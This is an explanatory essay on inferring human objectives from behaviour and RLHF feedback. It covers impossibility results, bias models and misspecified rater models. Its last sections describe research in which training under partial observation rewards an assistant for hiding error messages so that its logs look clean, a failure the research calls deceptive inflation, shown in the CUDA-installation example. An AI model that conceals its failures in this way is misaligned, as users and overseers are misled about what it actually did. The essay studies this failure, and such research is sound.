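The proofs put an upper limit on the length of the degenerate pairs, but they don't show that the sensible pair is any longer. The sensible pair could still be the 1,000,000-bit one, the shortest of all. The usual simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so if the sensible pair were only 20 bits shorter than a degenerate one, it would be about a million times as probable. Even a pair and its opposite are only approximately equal in length, and which is shorter may depend on whether the language has a built-in command for finding the largest item in a list or the smallest.

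The case against Occam's razor therefore also needs the claim that the sensible pair is well above the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. One is that human biases are full of detail. In an experiment on anchoring, where an irrelevant number influences a judgement, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is in every situation, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that judgements about what counts as a mistake vary between cultures, and within one person depending on the order of the questions. A sensible pair would then contain information about the person judging as well as the behaviour. Finally, people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding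 a simple recipe for extracting goals from behaviour.

The argument from detail works only if a full description of someone's biases and objective is longer than a full description of their behaviour. The description of behaviour is also enormous, and it already includes what they would pay for chocolate after seeing a high number. If the brain contains something like a set of goals and an imperfect search for ways to achieve them, the shortest description of behaviour might well refer to those goals.

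A better version of the argument uses the fact that a sensible pair also lets one compute how much the person loses through their own mistakes in each situation. For the degenerate pairs, this map of mistakes is trivial, because the indifferent and greedy planners never lose anything and the anti-greedy planner loses the same amount at every step. If no short program can derive the real map from behaviour, then a pair that contains the map must be longer than the behaviour alone. Nobody has found such a program, which is evidence for the conjecture but not proof.

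Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives another reason to doubt that a good description of people's behaviour will reveal their goals. Human decisions come from a messy set of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If there is any principled answer to what the brain is optimising, it is most likely something like reproductive success, which is not the objective we want to learn. Christiano also points out that more accurate prediction does not solve this problem. An AI system with a perfect model of a person's behaviour can imitate the person, mistakes included, but to do better than the person, it needs to know which parts of the behaviour to leave out. In a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, people are close enough to rational that a simple error model will work, but Christiano doubts that this would work for designing a city.

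### Choosing the possible biases in advance

One response is to consider only a few kinds of planner. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. Each hypothetical person in its model has a utility for every outcome, beliefs about the world, a level of random error and possibly a hyperbolic discount rate. Those who discount hyperbolically may be naïve or sophisticated, like the gym-goers. The model starts with a uniform prior over each quantity, within fixed limits, and updates it based on what the person does.

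In one example, Alice walks most of the way to a vegetarian café and then turns into a doughnut shop, although an identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started. If she had simply wanted doughnuts, she would have gone to the nearer shop. Under the model, either her choices are very random or she is naïve about temptation. If she is naïve, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist them on the way.

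In another example, someone eats at the doughnut shop two times out of three. The model still gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café. A model without time inconsistency infers that they prefer the doughnut shop and has to treat the café visit as random error.

Evans and colleagues left the degenerate explanations out of the family. Every hypothetical person in it pursues what they value, with lapses of a few specified kinds, and none pursues what they hate. Observation alone could not have settled this, because temptation and an anti-greedy planner predict the same behaviour. A learner that starts by assigning temptation twice the probability of an anti-greedy planner will keep that ratio after watching the person eat a thousand cakes. The 59% also depends partly on the prior, and it rises if the model starts with a lower probability of very random choices.

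*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) assumes a different kind of imperfection. It models people as alternating between planning and acting, which makes it possible to infer a goal even from a failed attempt to reach it. The assumption suits someone who walks into a dead end, but it wouldn't by itself explain the cake example.

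### Learning the planner from examples

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner. They used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. When they knew the reward, they could train the network to match behaviour. They could also hold the network fixed and adjust the reward until the policy matched the behaviour.

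They began by assuming that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough, since someone could consistently pursue the opposite of what they want, so they tried two further assumptions. The first is that the reward is already known for some tasks. The method learns the planner from those tasks and applies it to the rest. The second is that people are close to optimal. In this version, the method trains a network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, then adjusts that network and the reward together to fit the observed behaviour.

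The tests used simulated people on 14-by-14 grids, with rewards on seven squares. Some of the simulated people were optimal, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or hyperbolic discounters. Each type also came in a version that made random errors. There were 8,000 demonstrations in each run, of which the version with known rewards used 7,000 to learn the planner. Shah and colleagues then measured how much of the maximum possible reward one would get by planning perfectly for the inferred objective:

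| Method | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assume the person is optimal | 67.0% |
| Assume the person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Start from an optimal planner, then learn planner and reward together | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and reward together with no such start | 2.6% |

The last line is close to what we would expect from the impossibility theorem. For the optimal demonstrator, this version correctly predicted 72% of moves on new maps with rearranged walls, while the version that started from an optimal planner predicted 64%. The better predictor of behaviour therefore learned almost nothing useful about the objective. Accuracy is a rough measure here, because several moves are often equally good, but the contrast supports Christiano's point.

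When the demonstrator really was optimal, the two successful methods for learning the planner recovered 87% to 89% of the maximum reward, compared with 98% for an exact planning algorithm that assumed optimality. Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's imprecision outweighs the benefit of learning the bias, at least until such networks improve. But the exact algorithm recovered only 9% when the demonstrator made Boltzmann-style errors, so it was the better choice only when its assumption was about right.

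Knowing a person's rewards in some tasks rules out the degenerate pairs fairly naturally, because someone who wants different things in different tasks and mostly gets them is neither indifferent nor perverse. Even then, a planner could behave sensibly in those tasks and perversely in all others. Excluding such a planner requires a preference for simple ones, so Occam's razor does help once some rewards are known. But what we learn from these tasks may not apply to others. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people have the same biases across tasks, since they may well use different rules of thumb in each. For example, we might be confident that a chess player wants to win and learn a lot from their blunders, without learning anything about their biases in choosing what to eat.

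Some recent work on RLHF instead models the rater's bias more specifically. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lets the rater's assumed rationality vary with each response they judge. This requires some way to tell which responses are likely to mislead the rater.

### People who are still learning what they like

Someone may try several genres of film before finding out that they prefer thrillers. Their early choices are then poor evidence of their tastes, but how their choices change might be informative.

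In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees the choices of a person still learning which options are best, but not how much the person enjoyed each one. One version of the problem assumes only that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then learn the best option by always guessing the person's last choice. The observer's total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1, on a scale where rewards lie between 0 and 1.

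In general, the observer can't learn more than this. For example, a viewer who chooses flawlessly and watches only thrillers from the first day may enjoy nothing else or enjoy all genres equally.

In the other version, the viewer keeps making Boltzmann-style errors while their estimate of each genre's reward converges on the truth. If the observer knows how consistent the viewer is, they can infer the gaps between the rewards from how often the viewer chooses each genre, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The viewer's early experimentation distorts these frequencies, but it matters less as the record grows. If the viewer learns at a typical rate, a hundred times as many choices reduce the bound on the average error roughly tenfold. When choices have later consequences, the method recovers the long-run value $Q$ of each action, but the ambiguity about immediate rewards remains.

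A person's learning helps the observer only if it moves the person's estimate towards their true objective. If the viewer's estimate of the value of horror films settles 1 too high, the observer will infer the inflated value.

Other methods infer the reward from the direction in which behaviour changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) looks for a reward function that explains each update in an observed sequence of a learner's policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) works from actions alone, but assumes that the learner improves by small gradient steps of known size. Both treat changes in behaviour as improvements, so someone who goes from one cigarette a week to twenty a day would seem to be discovering how much they like smoking. The problem of the two minus signs therefore returns, because a learner moving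 steadily away from what they want would produce the same sequence as one moving towards the opposite reward. An observer could also intervene instead of just watching, which *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines for hidden user bias.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption about the planner or the reward normative if observation cannot establish it and it favours some compatible pairs over others. Two examples are "people are at least roughly rational" and "anchoring is a mistake and not a taste". Armstrong and Mindermann connect the need for such assumptions to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is. A wrong scientific assumption may eventually lead to a false prediction, but a wrong normative assumption need never do so, because the pairs it chooses between predict the same behaviour.

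Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, since their answers are behaviour too. When the cake eater says "I shouldn't have had that", an indifferent planner fits the remark as well as it fits eating the cake. The remark is evidence of what they want only if we assume that people are usually sincere when they express regret. We would also have to assume exceptions to sincerity, such as when a guest politely praises the host's cake.

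Yet people judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Hardly anyone thinks that the subjects in the anchoring experiment wanted to match prices to their social security numbers. The impossibility theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they did not learn from observation.

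Evans and colleagues provide some direct evidence. They showed 120 people a route like Alice's or a detour around the doughnut shop, each following two earlier trips to the café. Participants rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation, ahead of a wish for variety or a fondness for long walks. Agreement was weaker for the person who chose doughnuts two times out of three. Only 54% of 50 participants thought this person preferred the café, which is hard to distinguish from an even split.

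Agreement shows that people share assumptions, but not that the assumptions are right. People also don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A learner that adopts human assumptions may therefore have to choose which people's assumptions to use.

Looking inside the decision process might reduce the number of assumptions needed. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are good. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he is playing confidently. These objectives are opposites, but both lead her to call. If she were a computer program, we could check whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from his confidence.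 But this works only if we know what the program's variables represent, and the variables in a brain are not labelled.

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers whether a few labelled examples might be enough to teach a learner to tell preferences from biases. On the optimistic view, the examples would convey roughly what people mean by each term. The learner could then treat psychology papers and novels as information about what people want, and not just as more behaviour to predict. Language models readily classify anchoring as a bias, which is encouraging, although textbooks already call it one. On the pessimistic view, preferences and biases are too entangled for the labels to generalise to new cases. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste. A learner told to disregard it might also disregard some things that people enjoy.

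## How much damage does a slightly wrong rater model do?

No learner has an exact model of how people's preferences lead to their actions. It may mistake the effect of anchoring for a preference, or slightly overestimate how patient people are. Whether an approximately correct rater model gives an approximately correct objective depends on the kind of error and on how much information the learner already has about the objective.

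### Why a good fit is weak evidence

A wrong model can still fit behaviour well. Skalse and Abate note that the Boltzmann-rational model can reproduce any policy that takes every action with some positive probability, whatever discount factor the learner assumes. The learner therefore cannot tell from the fit which discount factor is right.

A commuter can drive straight to work, which is worth 0, or take a detour past a bakery. The detour has a reward of −8, and the bakery, one step later, has a reward of 10. The commuter's discount factor is 0.9, so the detour and bakery together are worth −8 + 9 = 1, and at the standard noise level the commuter takes the detour 73% of the time. A learner who knows the bakery's reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.5 infers that the detour has a reward of −4, because −4 + 5 is also 1. This learner predicts the commuter's behaviour perfectly but infers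 a penalty for the detour that is half its true size.

### What it means to tolerate an error

Skalse and Abate first define when two reward functions count as equivalent. Their strict standard requires the functions to rank all policies the same way, while their lenient standard requires only that they have the same best policies.

As before, the learner assumes the rater model $f$, while people in fact respond according to $g$. The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if it meets these conditions:

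1. Whenever $f(R_1)=g(R_2)$, the rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent. Any objective that the learner could settle on is then equivalent to the true one.
2. Everything that $g$ can produce, $f$ can produce too, so the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
3. Whenever $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, the two rewards are equivalent, so the learner would succeed if its model were correct.
4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

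The third condition excludes flukes in which people's errors happen to avoid exactly those cases that the model cannot tell apart.

When $f$ meets the third condition, there is a simple way to find every error it tolerates. The model is robust to $g$ exactly when $g$ differs from $f$ and $g(R)=f(t(R))$ for some rule $t$ that replaces each reward function with an equivalent one. In other words, people must behave just as the model predicts for someone with a harmlessly different objective. Skalse and Abate use this to work out what each of the standard models tolerates:

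| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if people take every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong noise level |
| Entropy-regularised | No simple description | A wrong noise level |

The optimality model tolerates no error because optimal behaviour reveals only which actions are best in each state, and the learner needs all of that information to find the best policies. Boltzmann-rational behaviour also reveals how strong the preferences are, so an error can distort those strengths without changing which action is best.

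The condition on the Boltzmann-rational model is fairly easy to meet. A rater choosing between two answers only has to pick the better one more than half the time. The raters with the large length bonus did not meet it, since 73% of them chose the worse answer.

### Noise level

If the learner assumes people are twice as consistent as they are, it infers reward gaps half their true size, but this doesn't change the ranking of policies.

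The noise level may differ between people with different objectives, but for any one person it has to be the same in every situation. If someone is careful at work but careless at home, their best action is still their most frequent one in both places, so a learner that assumes a single noise level finds the best policy. But it will exaggerate the stakes at work relative to those at home, and may rank other policies wrongly.

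### How far apart are two objectives?

Under both standards, even a tiny mistake in the ranking counts as a failure. We need a measure of distance between reward functions to ask whether small errors in the rater model cause only small errors in the objective.

The ordinary distance between two lists of rewards is a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. Multiplying every reward by 100 produces a distant list with the same ranking. A reward of 0.01 for A and 0 for B is very close to a reward of 0 for A and 0.01 for B, but the two lists rank A and B in opposite orders.

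Skalse and Abate use STARC (standardised reward comparison) metrics. They first remove the parts of each reward function that have no effect on the ranking, namely potential shaping and the redistribution of reward among outcomes with the same average. They then divide each result by its size, so that scale no longer matters. Finally, they measure the distance between the two results. The version they use most takes half the ordinary distance, which gives the scale from 0 to 1 described earlier. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two results.

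For a single choice among three answers, the first step just subtracts the average reward. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 are then about 0.19 away from rewards of 3, 1 and 0.

If the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards is small, optimising the learned reward is guaranteed to lose little true reward, as a share of the difference between the best and worst policies. When the distance is large, there must be some policy change that increases the learned reward but greatly reduces the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that any other measure with both properties agrees with theirs up to constant factors.

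### Discount factor

Now let the learner assume a discount factor of 0.89 for the commuter when the true one is 0.9, and suppose it knows neither reward. It sees the commuter take the detour 73% of the time, so it looks for rewards that make the trip worth 1. There are many:

| Inferred reward for the detour | Inferred reward for the bakery | Worth of the trip at 0.89 | Worth of the trip at 0.9 |
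|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 10 | 1 | 1.1 |
| −889 | 1,000 | 1 | 11 |
| 891 | −1,000 | 1 | −9 |

If the learner had assumed a discount factor of 0.9, there would have been just as many candidates, but all of them would have implied the same trip at 0.9. The ambiguity does harm only because the assumed discount factor is wrong. A helper that uses the last line with the commuter's real discount factor will advise driving straight to work.

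Using the learned reward with a discount factor of 0.89 doesn't solve the problem. The learner's candidates then agree with one another, but the true rewards might be −899 and 1,000, which also produce the observed behaviour at 0.9 but make the trip worth −9 at 0.89.

Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, prevents the learner from guaranteeing a STARC distance below 0.5, whichever discount factor it later uses. This holds for every rater model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including all three standard ones, as long as actions affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate find this surprising because reinforcement learning researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

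### Transition dynamics

The same is true of errors about how actions lead to outcomes. One of Skalse and Abate's examples is a slippery grid, where someone who tries to go right moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. The other directions work the same way.

Suppose two people are on a slippery floor, where trying to go right can send them straight right or along either diagonal to the right. The first person gets a reward of 1 for any of these three moves and −1 for any move to the left. The second gets −1 for going straight right but 2 for slipping diagonally to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Both get an average of 1 from trying to go right and 0 from trying to go up or down, so they behave identically. A learner that assumes the floor isn't slippery infers that both like moving right. On a dry floor, it would then steer the second person straight right,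 which they dislike.

The learner goes wrong whenever it assumes different dynamics from those the person plans with, whether the learner or the person is mistaken about the floor. The theorem again covers errors of any size, but a small error does much damage only when rewards are large, as in the example of the shortcut with two possible roads.

### Small changes to the policy

A model might also be slightly wrong everywhere, always predicting nearly the right behaviour. Skalse and Abate show that a model is robust to all such errors if and only if objectives that are far apart always produce behaviours far apart. No model in which behaviour varies continuously with the objective meets this condition.

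A slightly wrong rater model causes trouble when people are nearly indifferent. Someone who prefers A to B by 0.01 chooses A 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. Their objectives are at the maximum distance of 1, but an error of half a percentage point in the model is enough to make us mistake one for the other.

This result seems less worrying than the two about discounting and dynamics. The STARC distance measures error relative to what is at stake, so it can be large even though the nearly indifferent person loses only 0.01 by getting the wrong option. If we knew that the gap between the options was at least 1 in either direction, the person would choose A at least 73% or at most 27% of the time, and a small error could not reverse the preference. But Skalse and Abate prove that requiring the rewards themselves to be large doesn't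 solve the problem, because one can add a lot of potential shaping to a tiny preference.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They measure the error in the learned objective by the squared distance between its inferred parameters and the true parameters $\theta$. They measure the error in the rater model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the person's policy and the predicted one, which is 0 when the two agree. If a person makes a choice 73% of the time, the divergence is about 0.002 for a model that predicts 70% and 0.11 for a model that predicts 50%.

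Hong and colleagues begin with a negative result. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, preferring low numbers if $\theta$ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The learner sees a single pick, the number 1, and infers that $\theta$ is about 1. But people who like low numbers may also be strongly attracted to an extremely narrow band of numbers around 1. Narrowing the band can bring their policy as close as we like to the learner's model, yet the learner's inference is still as wrong as it could be. Hong and colleagues prove that one can construct such a person for any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any finite set of observations. The squared error is then more than half its largest possible value.

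They think this is unlikely in practice, because the construction puts the bias on exactly the actions the learner observed. Each of those actions is the person's most likely one, but the narrow bands around them have very little total probability, so such a person would hardly ever produce this data.

Their positive result needs the policies to be strongly log-concave. This means that, as $\theta$ changes, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least some constant $c>0$, for both the person and the model. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less popular, raising it further can't make the action popular again. Under this condition,

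$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi\big)\right]$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred parameter, $\theta^*$ the true one, $\pi^*$ the person's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the model's prediction for the true objective. The average on the left is over possible sets of observations, and the one on the right is over the situations that the person encounters.

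The Bradley–Terry model meets the condition with $c$ about 0.1 if the only unknown is the gap between two answers and that gap is at most 2. Suppose the model, given the true gap, predicts that raters will choose the better answer 70% of the time, but they actually choose it 73% of the time. The bound then allows an error of about 0.2 in the gap, and the actual error is about 0.15.

Log-concavity can fail even in simple problems. In a 3-by-3 grid that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. The condition also rules out ambiguity in the objective. If two parameter values explain the behaviour equally well, the curve between them is flat or dips, so no positive $c$ exists. Hong and colleagues explicitly assume a unique best-fitting objective because they regard identifiability as a separate question.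 Skalse and Abate object that the objective is not unique in most real cases, and that objectives with similar parameters need not be similar.

Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence that results from particular mistakes. For discount factors $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$, the bound is

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500, which is far too large to be of any practical use. The case for optimism therefore depends mostly on their experiments.

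The experiments used three 8-by-4 grids with lava, a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a farther goal worth 3. Moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time, and the discount factor was 0.98. The learner was given everything except the goal's value, for which it considered 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, and others discounted future rewards too heavily. In both cases, the error in the inferred value rose less than proportionally with the KL divergence, and small divergences caused only small errors.

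The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad and the learner has to infer where the pad is. Hong and colleagues also collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players, then gave the learner a series of player models that mixed this policy with a near-optimal one. The more weight the mixture gave to the human policy, the more accurately the learner located the pad. This is encouraging, but the series moved directly towards the policy trained on human play. Researchers who improve a model of human behaviour one bias at a time can't be sure that each change will bring it closer to how people actually behave.

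### Biases that make inference easier

An irrational person is not necessarily harder to learn from than a rational one. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people whose planning distorted the usual calculation. The distortions included random error, optimism, short-sightedness and misjudging one's control over events.

The experiment used 20 random environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. In each environment, three states carried a reward that could take one of four values, which gave 64 possible objectives. The learner observed 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and updated its beliefs by exact Bayesian inference. Its score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true objective, so lower was better.

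When the learner knew the bias exactly, it did better with a biased person than with a perfectly rational one at some setting of every bias type except a distortion of gains and losses based on prospect theory. With 30 steps, a certain degree of optimism worked best.

Chan and colleagues illustrate the reason with a driver whose preference for speed is unknown. A far-sighted driver takes the same path whether they care a lot about speed or only a little, so an observer can't infer the preference from the path. A short-sighted driver either merges and stays in lane or starts to pass on the right to make quick progress, depending on how much they like speed. An observer who knows the driver is short-sighted can therefore infer the preference from the path.

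But this works only if the learner has the right model. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated systematically biased people as rational apart from random noise, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour altogether. A learner that spreads its belief evenly over 64 objectives scores 4.2, while one that becomes confident in a wrong objective and gives the true one a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores a worse 6.9. The wrong model therefore did more harm than the bias itself, which often helped when the model was correct. A learner that had the type of bias right but its strength wrong could still do better than one that assumed only random noise.

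### Options the person never considered

Rater models also contain an assumption about which options people chose from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack with more peanuts on the same shelf. A learner that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

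If a person chooses something the learner's model ruled out, this shows that the model is wrong. Freedman and colleagues therefore study cases in which the choice is possible under the learner's model. They simulated people demonstrating routes through four 20-by-20 grids with lava, gave the learner various wrong assumptions about which routes the person had considered, and measured its regret relative to a learner with the correct assumption.

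The median regret was 0 for every type of mistake, because the learner usually chose the same best route. The mean was much higher for one type because of a few very bad cases. In this type, the learner wrongly assumed that the person had considered the best route, and left out other routes that the person had considered. At worst, a learner can mistake the person's choice for the worst one available and infer the opposite of what the person wants.

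A realistic bias was enough to mislead the learner. In one simulation, the best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, but the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so demonstrated a long route through lava. The learner treated the safe route as one the person had considered and rejected, which led to a regret of 0.666.

Some mistakes about which options a person had cancel out on average. Suppose the person would choose the same route from either of two sets of options, and is as likely to have the first set while the learner assumes the second as the other way round. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is then zero, because swapping the two sets turns every loss into an equal gain. The result doesn't cover cases where people consistently overlook more options than the learner assumes.

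### Why the theorems look worse than the experiments

Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every reward function, with rewards of any size and a separate reward for each combination of state, action and next state, whereas Hong and colleagues' experiments had only one unknown number. The commuter example shows how much the error depends on these assumptions. If the learner is given the bakery's reward of 10 and assumes a discount factor of 0.89, it infers −7.9 for the detour instead of the true −8. If it is given neither reward, the same small mistake in the discount factor can lead to errors of any size. If it is given only that the bakery's reward lies between −10 and 10, its estimate of the trip's value at the true discount factor is off by at most 0.1.

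Skalse and Abate similarly note in an appendix that their argument about wrong dynamics no longer applies if rewards depend only on the state and action, and not on where the action leads. Their argument about wrong discount factors no longer applies if only a single transition carries a reward. In these cases, the learner can still rarely recover the ranking exactly, but it may be able to recover it approximately. Even when the true objective is simple, the learner has to restrict its search to simple objectives, and it can't determine from observed behaviour which restriction is correct.

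A learner with few candidate objectives can also go wrong. Chan and colleagues' learner had only 64 to choose from and still did worse than if it had kept its starting beliefs, because some of the biases it ignored were large. Hong and colleagues started from a correct model and gradually increased the bias, which better tests the effect of a slightly wrong model.

When raters judge single answers, there is no discount factor or dynamics involved, so those two theorems don't apply. A small bias causes a small error in each comparison. With a length bonus of 0.05 per hundred words, the inferred quality gap between two answers that differ by 200 words is off by 0.1. But a language model trained on the learned reward may write answers 4,000 words longer than the alternatives. If the learned reward keeps rising with length at the same rate, the bonus for those extra words is 2, enough to outweigh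 a large difference in quality.

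## What can be recovered when raters see only part of what they judge?

Raters who judge sensibly can still mislead the learner if they don't see everything that happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early RLHF experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. They sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Software assistants raise the same problem because their users usually see a summary or a log, not every command the assistant ran.

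### What a clean log reveals

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who cares about what actually happened but has to guess it from an observation $o$. Several sequences of events $s$ may lead to the same observation. The rater gives each a probability $B(s\mid o)$, which need not be accurate. If $G(s)$ is the return of a sequence, meaning the total reward it brings, the rater values the observation at

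$$(BG)(o)=\sum_s B(s\mid o)\,G(s)$$

The rater then compares observations by the Bradley–Terry formula, with these averages in place of the rewards.

Suppose an assistant installs a program and the rater reads the log. A failure that shows up in the log is worth 0. A clean log can mean a success, worth $x$, or a failure whose error messages the assistant suppressed, worth $y$. On seeing a clean log, the rater believes that the installation succeeded with probability 0.9. In unlimited comparisons, raters prefer the clean log to the visible failure 69% of the time, which puts its average value at 0.8. The feedback therefore establishes that $0.9x+0.1y=0.8$, and nothing more:

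| Success, $x$ | Hidden failure, $y$ | Value of a clean log | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/9 | 0 | 0.8 | A working program, and hiding a failure makes it no worse |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | A clean log, whether or not the program works |
| 2 | −10 | 0.8 | Above all, no hidden failures |
| 0 | 8 | 0.8 | Hidden failures |

The belief matrix has a row for each observation and a column for each sequence of events. Here the rows are the log with an error and the clean log, and the columns are visible failure, success and hidden failure:

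$$B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0.9&0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

The difference $(0, 1, -9)$ makes success worth 1 more and hidden failure worth 9 less. Multiplying it by the matrix gives 0 in both rows, because $0.9\times1-0.1\times9=0$. Adding any multiple of it to the true returns therefore leaves the rater's value for every log unchanged, so every comparison stays the same too. Each line of the table differs from the others by such a multiple.

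Lang and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity apart from an added constant. A return function $\tilde G$ produces the same comparisons as the true return function $G$ exactly when $\tilde G=G+G'+c$, where $BG'=0$ and $G'$ is a sum of rewards for the states along a trajectory. Requiring $G'$ to be such a sum can remove some or all of the ambiguity. They call what remains the ambiguity of the return function, and unlike potential shaping, it can change which policy is best.

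### When training ignores what the rater missed

Ordinary RLHF assumes the rater saw everything, so it scores every clean log at 0.8. Suppose the assistant succeeds 90% of the time, and can either let errors show or suppress them. If it lets them show, its average score is $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. If it suppresses them, every log is clean and it scores 0.8, so training favours suppression. Suppression is worse for the person on the third line of the table, because it is worth $0.9\times2-0.1\times10=0.8$ to them, while letting errors show is worth 1.8.

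The rater's belief was accurate for the assistant that suppresses errors, since 90% of its clean logs come from successes. But the rater was too pessimistic about the honest assistant, whose clean logs always mean success. Lang and colleagues show that the problem would disappear if raters knew exactly which policy they were judging, understood the environment perfectly and updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but they regard this as unrealistic.

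Raters can't solve the problem by scoring clean logs higher or lower either. If clean logs score higher than visible failures, suppressing errors is the surest way to get one. If they score lower, an assistant that can fail openly on purpose scores highest by doing so. Honest effort produces a mixture of the two logs, so it doesn't score highest in either case. Lang and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that sometimes no pattern of rater answers would lead ordinary RLHF to the best policy.

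Lang and colleagues define two ways in which such training goes wrong, neither of which requires the system to intend anything. A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the best policy, it looks better to the raters and they overestimate its results by more on average. It shows overjustification if, compared with the best policy, the raters underestimate its results by less on average but it achieves less. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on a detailed account of last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next week's.

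When each state always produces the same observation, a policy that looks best to raters but isn't must show at least one of these failures, unless the truly best policy looks equally good. This follows because a policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the average overestimation minus the average underestimation. This difference is larger for a policy that looks at least as good as the best one but is worse, so that policy must have more overestimation or less underestimation than the best one.

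### Installing drivers and CUDA

In the main example of Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs graphics drivers, worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics cards. Success adds 10 and a failure costs 5. A failure with suppressed errors costs a further $r$, because people may dislike being kept in the dark. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure, and gives some probability to a hidden failure. With $r=1$, their formulas give these values for two cases:

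| After the drivers, the assistant… | True value (CUDA works 50% of the time) | Apparent value (50% suspicion) | True value (CUDA works 10% of the time) | Apparent value (90% suspicion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| tries CUDA and lets errors show | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training selects the assistant that hides errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. Hiding errors remains advantageous until the rater's suspicion exceeds $5/(5+r)$, or 83% here. At that point, a silent log looks as bad to the rater as an open failure. In simulations with CUDA working half the time, the trained policy switched at exactly this threshold.

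More suspicion is not always better, though. In the second case, CUDA will probably fail, so the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But a suspicious rater takes the short log as a sign of a hidden failure. The result is overjustification, in which training selects the assistant that attempts the installation openly and usually fails, because the rater can at least see from its log that it hid nothing.

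### A correct belief model can still leave large regret

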